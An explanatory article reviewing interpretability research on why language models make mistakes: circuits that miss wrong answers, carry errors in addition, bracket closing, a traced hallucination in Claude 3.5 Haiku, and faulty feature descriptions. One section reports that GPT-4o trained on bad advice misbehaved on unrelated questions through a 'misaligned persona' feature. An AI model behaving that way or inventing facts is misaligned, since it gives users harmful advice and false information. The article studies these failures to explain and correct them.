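| **Edge Pruning** | A program learns which connections to keep | 98.3% | 11.4% |

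Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced half of the mistakes. The circuits reproduced fewer because they are good at the task and usually gave the correct name when the full model didn't. Mistakes were so rare that the 26-head circuit still gave the same answer as the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

A common measure of faithfulness also did not reveal the problem. It compares how strongly the circuit and the model prefer the correct name on average, and a score of 1 means their preferences are equally strong. The 26-head circuit scored 0.956. The Edge Pruning circuits averaged 1.49, so they preferred the correct name more strongly than the model did.

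Filtering out mistakes can't be the only reason circuits reproduce right answers better than wrong ones, because Zhang and colleagues included mistakes when they searched for circuits. The model got only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts wrong, so the gap might have arisen because mistakes were rare. But a gap also appeared where mistakes were common. Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the search prompts wrong on multiple-choice science questions, and a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate test on the name task, giving mistakes half of the weight in ACDC's search raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the share of right answers reproduced from 98.7% to 91.0%.

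Mistakes may also be harder to reproduce because the model tends to prefer them only slightly over another answer. A small disturbance can reverse such a slight preference, whether or not the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with right answers that the model preferred by equally small margins. On the science questions that Llama-3.1 also answered, this reduced the share of right answers that one circuit reproduced from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for mistakes. Small margins can therefore account for the whole gap in some cases. On the name task, however, a gap remained for every circuit.

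A circuit can reproduce a model's mistakes at least as often as its right answers. One circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its right answers.

### Restoring the missing parts

A circuit could fail to reproduce a mistake because the model used a completely different mechanism, or because it used the same mechanism with some extra influence. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues had a program search for attention heads to add to the 26-head circuit at particular positions in the sentence. The program chose 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the additions raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. The share of right answers it reproduced fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

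Adding a comparable random set of heads reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%, so the program had found something more specific than a general tendency to make mistakes.

The original circuit contains heads that copy a name into the answer and heads that steer these copying heads away from the repeated name, "John" in the example. The larger circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original did not. In 120 of these, changing only the steering signal made the original circuit choose the wrong name.

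The object in the sentence affected this signal. If the sentence contained "gave a bone to", for example, the researchers would replace what the added heads had picked up from "bone" with what they would have picked up from "snack", and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Such replacements restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases, but they do not show which property of the object matters.

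Most of these mistakes therefore involved the same name-copying heads as the right answers, but with misleading signals from parts the original circuit left out. The larger circuit still missed 56 of the 225 mistakes, and other tasks and models may work differently.

### Right and wrong sums on one scale

Addition provides a clearer case of one mechanism producing both right and wrong answers. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. Its wrong digits were mostly off by one, which suggests mistakes in carrying. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down:

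carry potential = (sum of next column to the right)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

carry = whole-number part of (carry potential + noise)

For example, in 131 + 243 + 124, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 8, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 0.98 and the correct carry is 0. Wen and colleagues estimated that the noise in their experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Noise of that size would push 0.98 above 1 about 34% of the time, and the model would then write 5 in the hundreds column instead of 4. In 123 + 392 + 136, the carry potential is 1.51, which is so far from both 1 and 2 that a mistake would be extremely unlikely.

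The model's actual error rates showed this pattern, peaking where the carry potential was close to a whole number. The researchers could not have estimated the noise from correct sums alone.

To test the account, they pushed the model's internal state in the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one. In the group of sums they examined, those near a boundary switched to another digit after a smaller push than those far from one.

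They also used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's internal state, and replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with the two readings. This corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and preserved 98% of the right ones, raising accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. A further test showed that the carry was the main source of error. Replacing the carry reading with the true value raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the column sum reading with the true value raised it only to 90.5%.

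This account does not cover all arithmetic. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems and found that the models' mistakes did not fit it. When small Qwen models got a digit wrong in the lower columns, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the correct one. Off-by-one mistakes became more common in the higher columns.

Even addition errors have more than one cause. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made many mistakes in borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. These mistakes looked largely independent. If each borderline carry has a 2% chance of going wrong, a sum with 20 of them has a 67% chance of being right. But the models also misaligned the numbers they were adding, which noise in the carry would not explain. Together, the two kinds of mistake made up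 87.9% of the errors for Claude, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini.

That study classified the models' outputs but did not trace their causes inside the models. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that mistakes in tasks with many similar items happen instead because attention is not precise enough to pick out the right one.

### Reliable and unreliable parts

Sometimes a model gets every prompt wrong, so keeping only its correct answers would leave nothing to study. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to close the brackets in short lines of Python code. All four GPT-2 models scored 0% accuracy when they had to close four brackets.

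Most of these models still contained parts that could help them give the right answer. Rai and colleagues measured which answer each attention head favoured. Most of the accurate heads were accurate for only one number of brackets, but a few were accurate for several. In CodeLlama-7b, one head favoured the correct answer almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. The researchers concluded that mistakes occur when unreliable parts outweigh reliable ones.

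To test this, the researchers multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on 150 test prompts that needed three closing brackets and on 150 that needed four. The model still closed one or two brackets correctly, so the change did not simply make it write more of them. The same approach failed for GPT-2 Small with four brackets, and the researchers could not find out why.

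This is good evidence that the right answer was available inside the models, but weaker evidence about what caused any particular mistake, because the researchers strengthened the reliable heads instead of removing the unreliable ones. All the prompts also came from a few simple templates.

The experiment also showed that strengthening parts of a circuit can lower a model's accuracy instead of correcting its mistakes. When Rai and colleagues strengthened five heads found by a standard circuit search along with the ten reliable heads in GPT-2 Medium, accuracy dropped from about 100% to 4%.

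Nikankin and colleagues also found that many parts combine to produce an answer. In Llama3-8B, most of the important neurons in the arithmetic circuit implemented simple rules of thumb. One neuron, for instance, activated for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of answers in that range. Together, many overlapping rules can give the correct answer the highest score. On problems where a given rule applied, switching off all the neurons for that rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

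Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's mistakes by comparing 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. More rules applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. In total, however, the rules gave the correct answer less support on those problems. The researchers take this to be the main reason for the mistakes, but the difference was small and they did not test this explanation by strengthening the rules. They also measured support only for the correct answer, which cannot explain why the model chose a particular wrong one.

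### An invented answer

Language models sometimes make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

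The researchers had already studied how the model decides whether to answer a question about a person. Its "can't answer" features are active by default, but features that respond to familiar names can suppress them. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and it answered "Basketball". When it was asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, those features stayed active and it declined to answer.

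In the Karpathy case, the familiar-name features were weakly active even though the model did not know the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features enough, the model declined to name a paper. When they instead activated the features, the model chose a seemingly random sport for Batkin and invented a paper for Batson.

The mechanism that allowed a correct answer about Jordan therefore also contributed to a false one about Karpathy. Studying correct answers and refusals helped explain this mistake, but only because the researchers then tested the mechanism on the mistake itself.

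The explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The study also covers only one case in which the model made up an answer without intervention.

### Comparing a model before and after it goes wrong

Researchers can also look for the cause of bad behaviour by comparing two versions of a model. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, a problem known as emergent misalignment. OpenAI studied this in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder and found what it called a "misaligned persona" feature.

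OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compares the activity of about two million features before and after training on bad advice. Several of the features whose activity increased most related to misaligned personas, and OpenAI found that they were causally linked to the model's misbehaviour. Several of those whose activity decreased most related to a helpful assistant and were causally linked to good behaviour. The training may therefore have both strengthened harmful features and weakened helpful ones.

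Comparing feature activity only narrows the search for the cause of a particular bad answer, because a feature's activity can change a lot without causing that answer. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a two-step procedure that starts by selecting the features whose activity changed most.

### When the explanation is at fault

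This kind of analysis also depends on researchers understanding what each feature represents. Language models usually write the feature descriptions and often score them too. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people find faulty descriptions and identify their causes. Three experts used it to sort 16,384 features of the model Gemma-2-9b into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Number of features, by expert |
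|---|---|---|
| **Well-explained** | The descriptions match what activates the feature | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| **Noisy activation** | The feature responds to passages with no clear pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| **Missed context** | The descriptions leave out a shared topic or tone | 243 to 731 |
| **Missed syntax** | The descriptions leave out a shared spelling or word form | 70 to 1,187 |
| **Incoherent splitting** | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

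In one example of incoherent splitting, a feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description seemed accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two.

These counts are rough. Each expert gave final labels to only about 100 features by hand, and a program used those judgements to label the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the labels for 233 features against reference labels that one of them had made with help from a language model. The experts' own labels had average F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, where 1 is perfect, and the program's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29.

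Still, all three experts found noisy activation to be by far the most common failure. Noisy features had no clear pattern to describe, so better descriptions would not help, and researchers would probably have to retrain the sparse autoencoder. A baseline that relied on automatic scores alone recognised only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classed 58% as well-explained.

An explanation can also look convincing because of how the method works, regardless of what the model has learned. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) tested two popular methods of explaining language models. One treats strong attention between two words, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", as a sign that the model has represented a relationship between them. When the researchers shuffled the words' internal representations or added noise to the attention calculation, the resulting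 diagrams still looked linguistically sensible. In the middle layers, each word's position also held a mix of information from several words, so attention between two positions need not reflect a relationship between those two words.

The other method predicts a word's properties from the numbers that represent it inside BERT, an older language model. Researchers often take accurate predictions as evidence that the model has learned those properties. On 541 concepts, the predictions had an F1 score of 0.25, but the method could reach only 0.27 even when given the properties themselves as input. When Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might no longer be an animal, the score fell only to 0.23. This suggests that the score is weak evidence of whether BERT represents categories, although the drop may also have been small because categories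 were only some of the properties.

Shuffled properties scored 0.10, less than half the 0.25 that real properties scored, so Abdelhalim and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the shuffled ones scored nearly as well. The gap suggests that BERT's representations contain some information about the real properties. But completely random properties scored only 0.01, so much of the 0.10 came from patterns in the data that have nothing to do with what the words mean.
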